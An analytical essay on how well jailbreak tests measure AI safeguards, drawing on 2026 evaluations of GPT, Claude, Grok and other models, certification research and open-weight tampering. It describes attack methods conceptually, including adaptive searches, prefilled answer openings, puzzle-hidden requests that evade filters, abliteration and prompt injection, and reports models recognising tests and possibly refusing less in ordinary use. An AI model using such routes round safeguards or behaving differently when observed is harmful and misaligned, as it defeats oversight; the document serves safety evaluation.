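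Experts may soon need less time to jailbreak each system. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program did most of the attacking, the hours experts spent would be a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak.

### One model, three results

The institute broke OpenAI's safeguards again in 2026. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but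 the institute could not verify the final version, the one released to the public.

OpenAI reports that its testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, was its most intensive up to that point. Besides using human experts, it ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tries the jailbreak again.

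Even so, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. That article is the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI says it blocked the particular attacks the institute reported.

An independent test in July 2026 gave a much better result. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, attacked four leading models with combinations of 67 known techniques, most of them from public sources. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team tried 1,000 random combinations on each model and 500 expert-designed ones. The attackers could write the system's standing instructions and invent earlier turns of the conversation. They counted a combination as universal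 if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
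| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. More than three-quarters of the experts' combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, while the same combinations failed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Because all four models faced the same attacks, this comparison is fairer than any comparison of companies' own tests.

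FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), exaggerates one result. It says that $58 bought an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". The technical report requires success in only one field and records that the experts' combinations produced no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, because the test was static. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that learn from the target's responses, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Even for static attacks, 1,000 failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 0.3% of such combinations are universal. The Japanese armour standard uses the same formula for bullets. The 67 techniques can produce more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. FAR.AI says its result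 is "not a certificate of safety".

The $14,000 is the estimated minimum for someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools, so an expert might break these models for less. An expert who charged $500 an hour and needed ten hours would cost $5,000. The UK institute's experts had broken earlier versions of GPT-5.6 within hours, though they may have had inside help. OpenAI had since blocked what they found, which may be part of the reason FAR.AI found nothing.

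OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks. This figure appears to be for the model without the classifiers around it, since OpenAI gives it while discussing improvements to the model itself. If so, the classifiers must have provided much of the protection in FAR.AI's test.

The three results are compatible. A model can refuse 59% of one set of attacks by itself, stop all of another set with the help of its classifiers, and still be defeated by experts who have a few hours to study it. FAR.AI's result makes GPT-5.6 Sol look safer than the institute's does. The institute's result is more relevant to anyone worried about a skilled and patient attacker, even though it comes from versions that OpenAI had not yet released.

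Claude Fable 5 has a similarly mixed record. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) reported in June that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks within days of its release. A few weeks later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. The earlier bypass may have worked on only a few requests, or Anthropic may have blocked it by then.

### GPT-6 Astra

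GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A universal jailbreak for Astra would therefore be worth more to a criminal than one for any earlier OpenAI model.

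Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, down from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote the test, ran it and trained the model, so this is closer to an armourer's trial of his own work than to FAR.AI's trial. The result is still good evidence of progress, provided that OpenAI did not train Astra on very similar attacks.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes two further kinds of test. In regression testing, the company reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they still fail. This is a sensible use of a static set, because an old attack that starts working again is a real fault and is easy to find. The company also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers, which should be more informative about new attacks. But neither announcement states how long those attackers ran, how many universal jailbreaks they found or what counted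 as one.

OpenAI expects the stronger safeguards to cause legitimate users more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warns that they may interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It gives no rate for these false alarms to compare with the 91.5%.

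## Whether any test can cover an open-ended set of attacks

GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, but criminals will write jailbreaks that are not in the set. The buyer of a tested breastplate had a similar problem, since no enemy would fire the same shot as the smith, though the buyer could at least infer that the breastplate would stop any weaker shot.

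The argument that attack tests cannot give AI safeguards comparable assurance has four premises:

1. A passed test supports claims only about threats that it represents, or that are weaker than the ones in the test.
2. Nobody knows how to rank attacks on language safeguards from weak to strong.
3. Attackers choose their attack after seeing the defence.
4. The set of possible attacks has no boundary.

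If all of these are true, no finite number of failed attacks can show that a safeguard will stop other attacks, the way one well-loaded shot showed that a breastplate would stop weaker shots. The lack of a ranking matters most. If testers could rank attacks by strength, they could test with one near the top. Attackers' ability to adapt and their endless options would then hardly matter, because nearly every attack they could choose would be weaker than the one tested.

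### Gunners adapted too

This argument partly applies to armour too. A gunner who saw a thick breastplate could aim at the face, wait for the man to come closer or shoot his horse. Gunmakers also adapted, over decades. But in a battle, a gunner had only the gun he had brought. He had never practised on that breastplate, and piercing it would not help anyone pierce the next one.

A man in armour could also be killed in endless ways, and a gun test was no evidence about fire or deep water. But the power of handheld guns had a practical limit, because a heavier or faster ball kicks the gun back harder, and a soldier has to carry the gun and keep hold of it. An armourer who tested with the most powerful gun a man could fire would have covered nearly every handheld gun of his day.

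Chatbot messages have a maximum length, so the number of possible messages is also finite, but testers can only ever try a negligible share of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different messages of just 100 tokens.

### What a clean record shows

Without a ranking, a tester has to rely on counting attempts, as the Japanese armour standard does with its 59 shots. If a safeguard stops all *n* independent attempts of the same kind, the tester can be 95% confident that its long-run failure rate against such attempts is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

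| Attempts without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Tries that give an even chance of success at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 |
| 6 | 39% | 2 |
| 59 | 5% | 14 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 700 |

For a long test, the last column is about 23% of the first, so after a test in which no attack succeeded, an attacker might need less than a quarter as many tries as the tester made. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, 10,000 independent tries would succeed about ten times on average, and the chance that none succeeds is about 1 in 22,000.

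Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software before chatbots existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discussed a rule that critical aircraft systems should have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By their reasoning, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure should give it a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for another *t* hours without one. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

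An observer with good reason to trust the developer could start from a more favourable opinion. Littlewood and Strigini use a rule under which a method that has worked *n* times out of *n* has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of working next time, so ten successes in a row give only 92%. AI safeguards have no such record, since by 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a way through every system it had tested.

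Repairing each hole as testers find it also helps less and less. In a military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the expected time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and repairs, and 1,054 units after 130. Reaching the second figure took nearly twelve times as much testing as reaching the first, for less than a fourfold improvement, because the common faults had shown up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Attackers look for such faults, which an ordinary user will probably never meet.

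### Attackers do not pick at random

Even the modest guarantees in the table hold only if the attempts are independent and represent what attackers will do. Three thousand variations on one attack provide little more evidence than a single attempt.

Suppose a classifier misses every request written in one rare style, and that only one attack in a million uses this style. A tester who draws 3,000 attacks at random has a 99.7% chance of seeing no failure, and will correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But someone who discovers the style will succeed every time, because the tester's figure applies only to attacks chosen at random.

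Feedback makes such gaps much easier to find. A thief who guesses a four-digit code at random has one chance in 10,000 per guess. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, the thief can find the digits one at a time, in at most 40 guesses. In the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues, a program used similar feedback about which failed attempts had come closest.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

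Testers can also learn from near misses, as an armourer could by measuring the depth of each dent instead of only noting that the plate held. A model may answer the same query differently each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate the probability that a query will draw out a particular harmful answer rather than recording only whether it did.

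They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability for the best query in *n*, then −log *Q*(*n*) falls roughly as a power of *n*. For example, if the best query in 100 has a chance of 10⁻⁶ and the best in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, the best query in 100,000 will have an exponent of about 1.8, or a 1.7% chance. An attacker could send that query a few hundred times and expect to get the answer. A tester who had sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

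Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes the figure was 72%, and some forecasts missed by far more. The forecasts underestimated the danger about a third of the time.

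This improves on counting failures, since a developer could foresee failures before anyone had broken the model. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt, and they acknowledge that real attackers may. The forecast covers more attempts of the same kind, but a new kind of attack could still be much more likely to succeed.

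### Ranking attacks by effort

The number of hours experts spend attacking a safeguard might substitute for the missing ranking. If a safeguard holds out against a skilled team for thirty hours, it seems reasonable to expect it to stop someone who has ten minutes.

An attack that expert testers miss would often take a lot of effort to find, but once someone has found it, another person may be able to copy it in ten minutes. Experts can also miss a simple attack because they are busy looking for clever ones.

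*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) also provides direct evidence against a single scale of strength. The researchers tried 100 jailbreaks, most of them from public sources, on six models that anyone can download. A DeepSeek model refused all 100, while 56 succeeded against IBM's Granite. When the attacks instead spread a request over four turns of conversation, the DeepSeek model failed in 76% of conversations and Granite in 60%.

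If attacks could be ranked on a single scale of strength, this should not happen. The first result would mean that DeepSeek's model could withstand stronger attacks than Granite could, so any attack that beat it should also beat Granite, and DeepSeek's model could never have the higher failure rate. A monitor could stop the conversations, but it missed 88% of the successful jailbreaks, so it probably does not explain the reversal.

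Littlewood and Strigini had noticed the same difficulty with ordinary software. Engineers can build a bridge to bear more than its expected load, but software fails because of particular combinations of events, not "excessive levels of some identifiable stress factor". A software tester therefore cannot add a 25% margin, as a gun proofer does, because the tester does not know what to increase.

### Banning the attacker

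A company can limit an attacker's tries by closing the attacker's account, whereas an enemy gunner could keep shooting until he ran out of powder. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of success and the company closes any account after 20 blocked messages. Each account then gives the attacker a 2% chance, so the attacker would need about 50 accounts on average to get one answer. The search program of Nasr and colleagues, which used up to 800 queries on a task, might need 40 accounts.

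Limits like these make a clean test much more valuable. A safeguard that fails 0.1% of the time is useless against someone with 10,000 tries but fairly good against someone with 20. Keeping the design secret also helps, though perhaps not much, since the same program usually beat the MELON defence even without a description of it.

But attackers can practise elsewhere, on a model they have downloaded or on a competitor's service with looser rules. If a method works there, they may need only a few tries on the real target. They can also share what they find. Nobody can ban someone from using a model that runs on their own computer.

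The limits also affect innocent people. If a system flags 0.05% of ordinary messages, someone who sends 100 a day will collect 20 flags in a little over a year. A chemist whose work sets off the classifier more often could lose their account within weeks. The company would need either people to review such cases or a looser limit, which would give attackers more tries.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

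Some computer scientists have tried to prove that no filter can work perfectly. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail deciding which programs an AI agent may run can both block every dangerous program and let every safe one through. It also proves that no finite blacklist can block all the dangerous ones. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a related result about text, that for some policies no procedure can decide every case correctly. Under those policies, a guard that never lets a forbidden output through must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

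These proofs rule out a perfect safety classifier, which no developer has built. They also assume an unlimited number of programs or texts, while a real chatbot can only handle text up to a maximum length. The outputs lost to a strict guard may be worthless. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* acknowledges this and leaves open whether weaker guarantees are possible.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the practical problem, because its proof is about how much computing a filter can use. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that its author can lock quickly but that takes everyone else a fixed amount of computing to open.

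In the classic puzzle, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time. The puzzle's author has a shortcut because they know the two prime numbers that multiply to give *n*. Suppose *n* is 77, or 7 × 11, and the starting number is 2. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024 and leaves a remainder of 16. Someone who knows the primes can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4, and get 2⁴ = 16 almost at once. Real puzzles use enormous numbers and far more squarings.

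In the proof, the attacker hides a forbidden request in a puzzle. A program that writes innocent prompts normally chooses between words at random, and the attacker uses the puzzle to make those choices instead. The resulting prompt looks ordinary. The chatbot recovers the puzzle from the words, solves it and obeys the request. A filter that runs much faster than the chatbot does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without solving it, the filter cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

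The proof shows that such a chatbot could exist, but not that Claude or ChatGPT is one. It concerns specially constructed models, and Ball and colleagues admit that theirs may behave in a contrived way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore goes too far in stating that systems with such filters "can never be completely safe", though that may well be true.

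The proof matters in practice because most filters are much smaller than the models they guard, as Ball and colleagues point out in a later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). They also argue that auditors need access to a model's internals. The first check in Anthropic's newest system already reads signals from inside the chatbot's own network. The proof covers only filters without such access, so it does not apply directly to that system, but this is not evidence that the system is secure.

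### Narrow fields

Ball and colleagues also prove that filters on a model's answers can fail, even when the filters have more computing power than the model. But this proof applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example of such harm is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They write that output filters are "trivial to construct" where harm is easy to recognise.

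This helps developers who concentrate on a few fields, such as chemical weapons. There are endless ways to ask about a nerve agent, but far fewer pieces of information that would help someone make one. An output classifier can look for that information in the answer, however the question was phrased.

Harm is not always easy to recognise even in a narrow field, and disguised answers got past Anthropic's classifiers. The boundary of the field is also unclear, because a trained chemist may need only an answer that would look normal in a university laboratory. A narrow field reduces the information a classifier has to recognise, but that information can still appear in a huge number of forms.

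### When layers fail together

If an input classifier and an output classifier each miss 1% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 0.01% only if the two fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs written by independent teams can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose two classifiers each miss 0.1% of easy attacks, which make up 99% of the total, and 90% of hard attacks, which make up the other 1%. Each classifier misses about 1% of attacks overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both miss about 0.81% of attacks, which is 81 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. An attacker who sends only hard attacks gets past both classifiers 81% of the time.

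Layers are still worth having, as the replayed attacks from Anthropic's first bounty showed, and they help most when they fail for different reasons. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s assumed that safety software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well it had performed in tests. Littlewood and Strigini connect this assumption with the practice of adding separate safety mechanisms. For chemical weapons, a supplier who checks customers before selling them ingredients could provide separate protection, because a cleverly worded prompt would not help an attacker get past the supplier.

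### Guarantees by proof

Some researchers try to prove that a classifier will withstand every attack within a defined set. They have had the most success with images. An attacker can sometimes make a classifier mistake one object for another by changing the pixels slightly. A robustness certificate guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the classifier's decision.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks that limit how fast a score can change as the image changes. Suppose a positive score means "cat", and the score can change by at most *K* for each unit of distance between two images. If an image scores *f*, any change smaller than |*f*|/*K* must leave the decision the same. With a score of 3 and *K* = 2, the guarantee covers every change smaller than 1.5, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This is possible because distance ranks changes by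 size, while jailbreaks have no such ranking. Hu and colleagues have scaled this method to networks of one to two billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training.

Randomised smoothing, which dates from 2019, works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, the method guarantees, with a stated level of confidence, that a small change to the original image cannot overturn the result. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), certifying one input typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies.

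Language has no equally good measure of distance. Researchers usually count changed characters or tokens, but adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a complete rewrite can leave the meaning unchanged.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a method for stopping attacks that add nonsense to the end of a forbidden request. The program removes tokens from the end one at a time, up to a limit of, say, 20, and runs a safety filter on what remains each time. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added no more than 20 tokens, one of these versions must be the original request, so the program will reject the prompt if the filter recognises that request as forbidden.

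The guarantee is therefore exactly as good as the filter. With Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee covered 92% of the harmful requests in the test, and the system correctly accepted 97% of harmless prompts. Checking for 20 tokens added at the end of a prompt takes 21 runs of the filter. But if the attacker can scatter them through a 100-token prompt, there are more than 500 billion billion ways to choose which 20 to erase.

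*SmoothLLM* (2023) makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses. If the changes have an 80% chance of breaking the attack in each copy, the attack will fail in at least half of ten copies 99.4% of the time. If the chance is only 10%, that happens 0.2% of the time, so voting helps only when random changes are likely to break the attack.

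The original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once enough of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this rarely holds. In one experiment, the curve they fitted to the attack's success rate fell quickly as they changed more characters, but levelled off at 1.3% rather than zero. They propose a weaker guarantee that allows for occasional successful attacks, but tested it only on two small models and assumed attackers would not adapt to the random changes.

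In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report much stronger results for a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method hides a random selection of tokens in each copy before the vote. With 70% of tokens visible, they say they can typically guarantee that changing eight tokens won't change the decision.

This cannot be right, because a change to one token will appear in 70% of the copies, and a guarantee has to allow for all of those copies voting the wrong way. The proof requires more than half of the copies to contain no changed token, but the theorem states a weaker condition, which the proof does not support. With the correct condition, the method guarantees nothing when 70% of tokens are visible. With 10% visible, it could cover at most six changed tokens, and the model's score on a general-knowledge test falls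 from 68% to 34%.

Even a correct certificate applies only to the changes it describes. The jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected are mostly fluent stories, role-play and hypothetical situations, with no nonsense to erase. On average across the six models, they worked 13.33% of the time without any defence, 13.16% with erase-and-check (whether it erased up to a tenth of the prompt or up to half), and 15.17% with SmoothLLM.

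These small differences mean little. Erase-and-check appeared to raise the success rate against DeepSeek's model from 0 to 11%. A filter that only blocks prompts cannot do that, so chance or mistakes by the automatic judge must have affected the figures. But there is no sign that either defence helped much against this kind of attack, even though Pratap and colleagues had not adapted the jailbreaks to the defences.

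## Whether the system tested is the system in use

A samurai who bought a tested cuirass wore the same plate the smith had shot. A chatbot's users cannot be sure they are using the system that attackers tested, because the company can change it afterwards, and often does so in response to what the attackers found.

### Copies that pass and fail together

Unlike breastplates, copies of a program are identical, so a tester who attacks one copy of a chatbot has in effect attacked every copy that runs with the same settings. Sir Henry Lee was wrong to generalise in this way in 1590, when he judged all English iron by one plate. Someone who has the program's file can confirm that it is the tested one by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. People who use a model through a company's website can't check the file, so they have to trust the company that it is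 the tested one.

Identical copies also share every weakness. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 cuirasses made separately, each with a 5% chance of failing when shot. If an enemy shoots all 1,000, the insurer can expect about 50 failures, and nearly always between 30 and 70. Now suppose it covers 1,000 businesses that use the same chatbot, and there is a 5% chance that somebody finds a universal jailbreak this year. The average number of businesses exposed is again 50, but the actual number will be either none or all 1,000.

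A weakness found in one model can also persist in its successor. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that when FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, in May 2026, a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that the confidentiality agreements in bounty programmes do not clearly allow someone who finds such a jailbreak to warn the other companies.

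A company that runs the model on its own computers can repair every copy at once, whereas police forces had to replace their Zylon vests one by one.

### Passing the same attack twice

A smith could fire only a few shots at a cuirass before ruining it, but a tester can send a chatbot three million attacks without weakening it. Testers can therefore gather far more evidence than armourers could, as long as the developer does not change the system.

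When someone finds an attack that works, developers usually train the model or its classifiers to block it, as they should. Repeating the attack is then a much weaker test of the system. Similarly, a smith who riveted a patch over a dent and shot at it would learn whether the patch was sound, but nothing new about the rest of the cuirass.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a repair of this kind. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search had a 10% success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the rate fell to zero after repairs. But the UK AI Security Institute had broken the safeguards in every round of its own testing, and even after OpenAI's repairs it expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

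The zero result is good evidence that OpenAI blocked one attack. The institute's results are a better guide to what a new attacker could do, although its experts could read OpenAI's exact policies and the monitoring model's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the old cybersecurity jailbreaks and systematic variations on them no longer produced working exploits in the company's test of the model. New searches then found other jailbreaks that did get help with exploits, and OpenAI took measures against those too.

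A developer can make the retest more informative by keeping some attacks out of training. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks from an attack program that it had not used to generate training data. If Astra's 91.5% refusal rate comes from this set, Astra must have refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar half, even if it refused everything in the other half. That is real progress, but the comparison with the 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol favours Astra, because the attacks in the set were designed to beat earlier GPT models.

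### Two systems called Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that automated attacks succeeded against it 5.4% of the time in tests, compared with 56.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Three days later the US government put export controls on the model, after Amazon researchers had got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone.

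Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and put the model back on sale on 1 July. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

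The test results from before the release therefore describe a system that the public could use for only three days. In July, FAR.AI probably attacked the second version, which has the same name. The extra classifier is very unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, but any earlier measurement of false alarms is out of date. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards, which is the right way to handle such a change. However, the source for its favourable verdict is Anthropic's announcement, which gives no figures from those tests.

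OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards before release. The Decoder reports that a configuration problem in the deployed version kept the UK institute from checking the update, so the institute's six-hour jailbreak is evidence about the earlier version.

A classifier that worked well on one model may need replacing for the next. Some of OpenAI's classifiers read signals inside the chatbot's network, and OpenAI has to train and tune these separately for each model because the signals differ. A good result for GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers therefore doesn't show that Astra's work well.

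### Exemptions, settings and tools

Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately give some customers weaker safeguards. Anthropic released the model behind Fable 5 to a small group of security organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement. OpenAI has a setting called Daybreak Blue for approved defenders, who may need to write an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests, the setting raised Astra's completion rate on such exploit tasks from 2.4% to 92%.

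A test of the ordinary setting is almost no guide to what Astra will do under Daybreak Blue. The exemption is narrower than the 92% suggests, because Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader set of cybersecurity tasks. But a criminal who took over an approved account could still get a lot of help without a jailbreak. In its 2025 report on protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, Anthropic listed trusted users' exemptions as a possible route for attackers, though it considered this unlikely.

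OpenAI also makes Astra stricter for accounts it considers high-risk. A tester who kept setting off alarms on an ordinary account might therefore be attacking a stricter system than a criminal with a new account would.

A small option in the interface can matter just as much. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro helped with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but with up to 99.4% when they wrote the opening of its answer. Someone who tested the model through a service that doesn't let users write the opening could have given it an excellent safety rating.

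Companies cannot test every combination of settings, so they sometimes use the results from one to judge another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computing power for each answer. This type test is reasonable if the extra computing power does not affect the safeguards. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the difference might matter.

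Added tools are harder to treat this way because they give attackers new routes, such as prompt injections hidden in email, that a test of ordinary conversations would not reveal. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks on Astra in tasks involving programming, tools and computer use. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

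On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model as the chatbot. An agent that works all day may read far more untrusted material than the chatbot and take more actions before anyone checks them. The jailbreak results from early September cannot account for that difference.

Recent models also often show signs of recognising a test, which a breastplate cannot do. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw such signs in 41.1% of samples from Astra at high reasoning effort. This matters more for refusals than for a simple classifier, because the network that recognises the test also produces the refusals and might refuse less often in ordinary use. A simple classifier only turns text into a score, so the same text should get the same score whether a tester or a criminal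 submits it.

### Weights that anyone can edit

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and alter it. *INSEP* (2026), a study of how to protect such models, explains that a company hosting its own model can add filters, limit use and cut off abusers. These measures don't apply to someone who runs their own copy. The only safeguards in that copy are those in the weights, which the user can change.

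Removing a model's refusals can take very little work. They depend heavily on a particular pattern of activity inside the network, which a single mathematical edit to the weights can suppress. This edit, called abliteration, requires no further training, and free tools automate it. A test of a published model's refusals therefore applies only to the unaltered file, and a criminal has no reason to leave it that way.

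Users can weaken the safeguards by accident. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning (further training) on harmless material made models less safe. If a hospital fine-tuned a published model on its own paperwork, the model could refuse fewer harmful requests than the tested version did, and the hospital might not notice.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such changes, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that hostile fine-tuning has repeatedly undone even those designed to resist it, within dozens of training steps. The tests of these defences have also been narrow. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that abliteration and another method that involves no fine-tuning got past protections against fine-tuning. According to *INSEP*, the defences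 against abliteration had each faced at most one such attack.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained this way resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, over a hundred times the number of steps that had defeated other defences.

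That result is now in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the resistance, using few resources, in a model without the filtering by changing its parameterisation, roughly the way its weights encode the network. If the finding holds, the 10,000 steps may have had little to do with the missing knowledge. Filtering could still be worthwhile, because a model that has never read a dangerous recipe has to get it from another source. But 10,000 steps is not a proof load that guarantees resistance to other methods.

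Models that anyone can download also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even a perfect safeguard might prevent criminals from using a closed model's hacking capabilities for only about half a year, after which they could download a similar model and remove its refusals.

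### Retesting and repair

If chatbots came under the same rule as altered guns, testers would attack the system again after a change to the model, classifiers, settings or tools. Rerunning old attacks takes little computing, and it would have caught the jailbreak that DeepSeek's new model inherited. Searching for new attacks takes much more. OpenAI measured one portion of its automated attacks on Astra at the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 chip, which would be hard to repeat for every small update.

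Monitoring can help between tests, since criminals may use an attack that no tester has found. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in 2025, it said it expected new jailbreaks and planned to detect them and keep improving its defences. But how well monitoring works depends on how people access the model. OpenAI's system for detecting agents that exceed their instructions does not cover Astra in one of the company's programming interfaces. In another, it cannot always link requests or pause a conversation. OpenAI monitors for misuse separately, but a tester would need to know which monitors of either kind were running.

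There is little public evidence on how quickly companies repair jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish repair times for each model. The best-documented case is Fable 5, where 18 days passed between the government's order and the end of the restrictions. Anthropic spent some of that time reviewing the evidence with the government, so the classifier may have been ready sooner. Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry, because it could not sell the model in the meantime.

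Four private companies began attacking GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch on 9 July, so no repair can have taken more than 36 days. However, OpenAI could still delay the launch if it needed more time.

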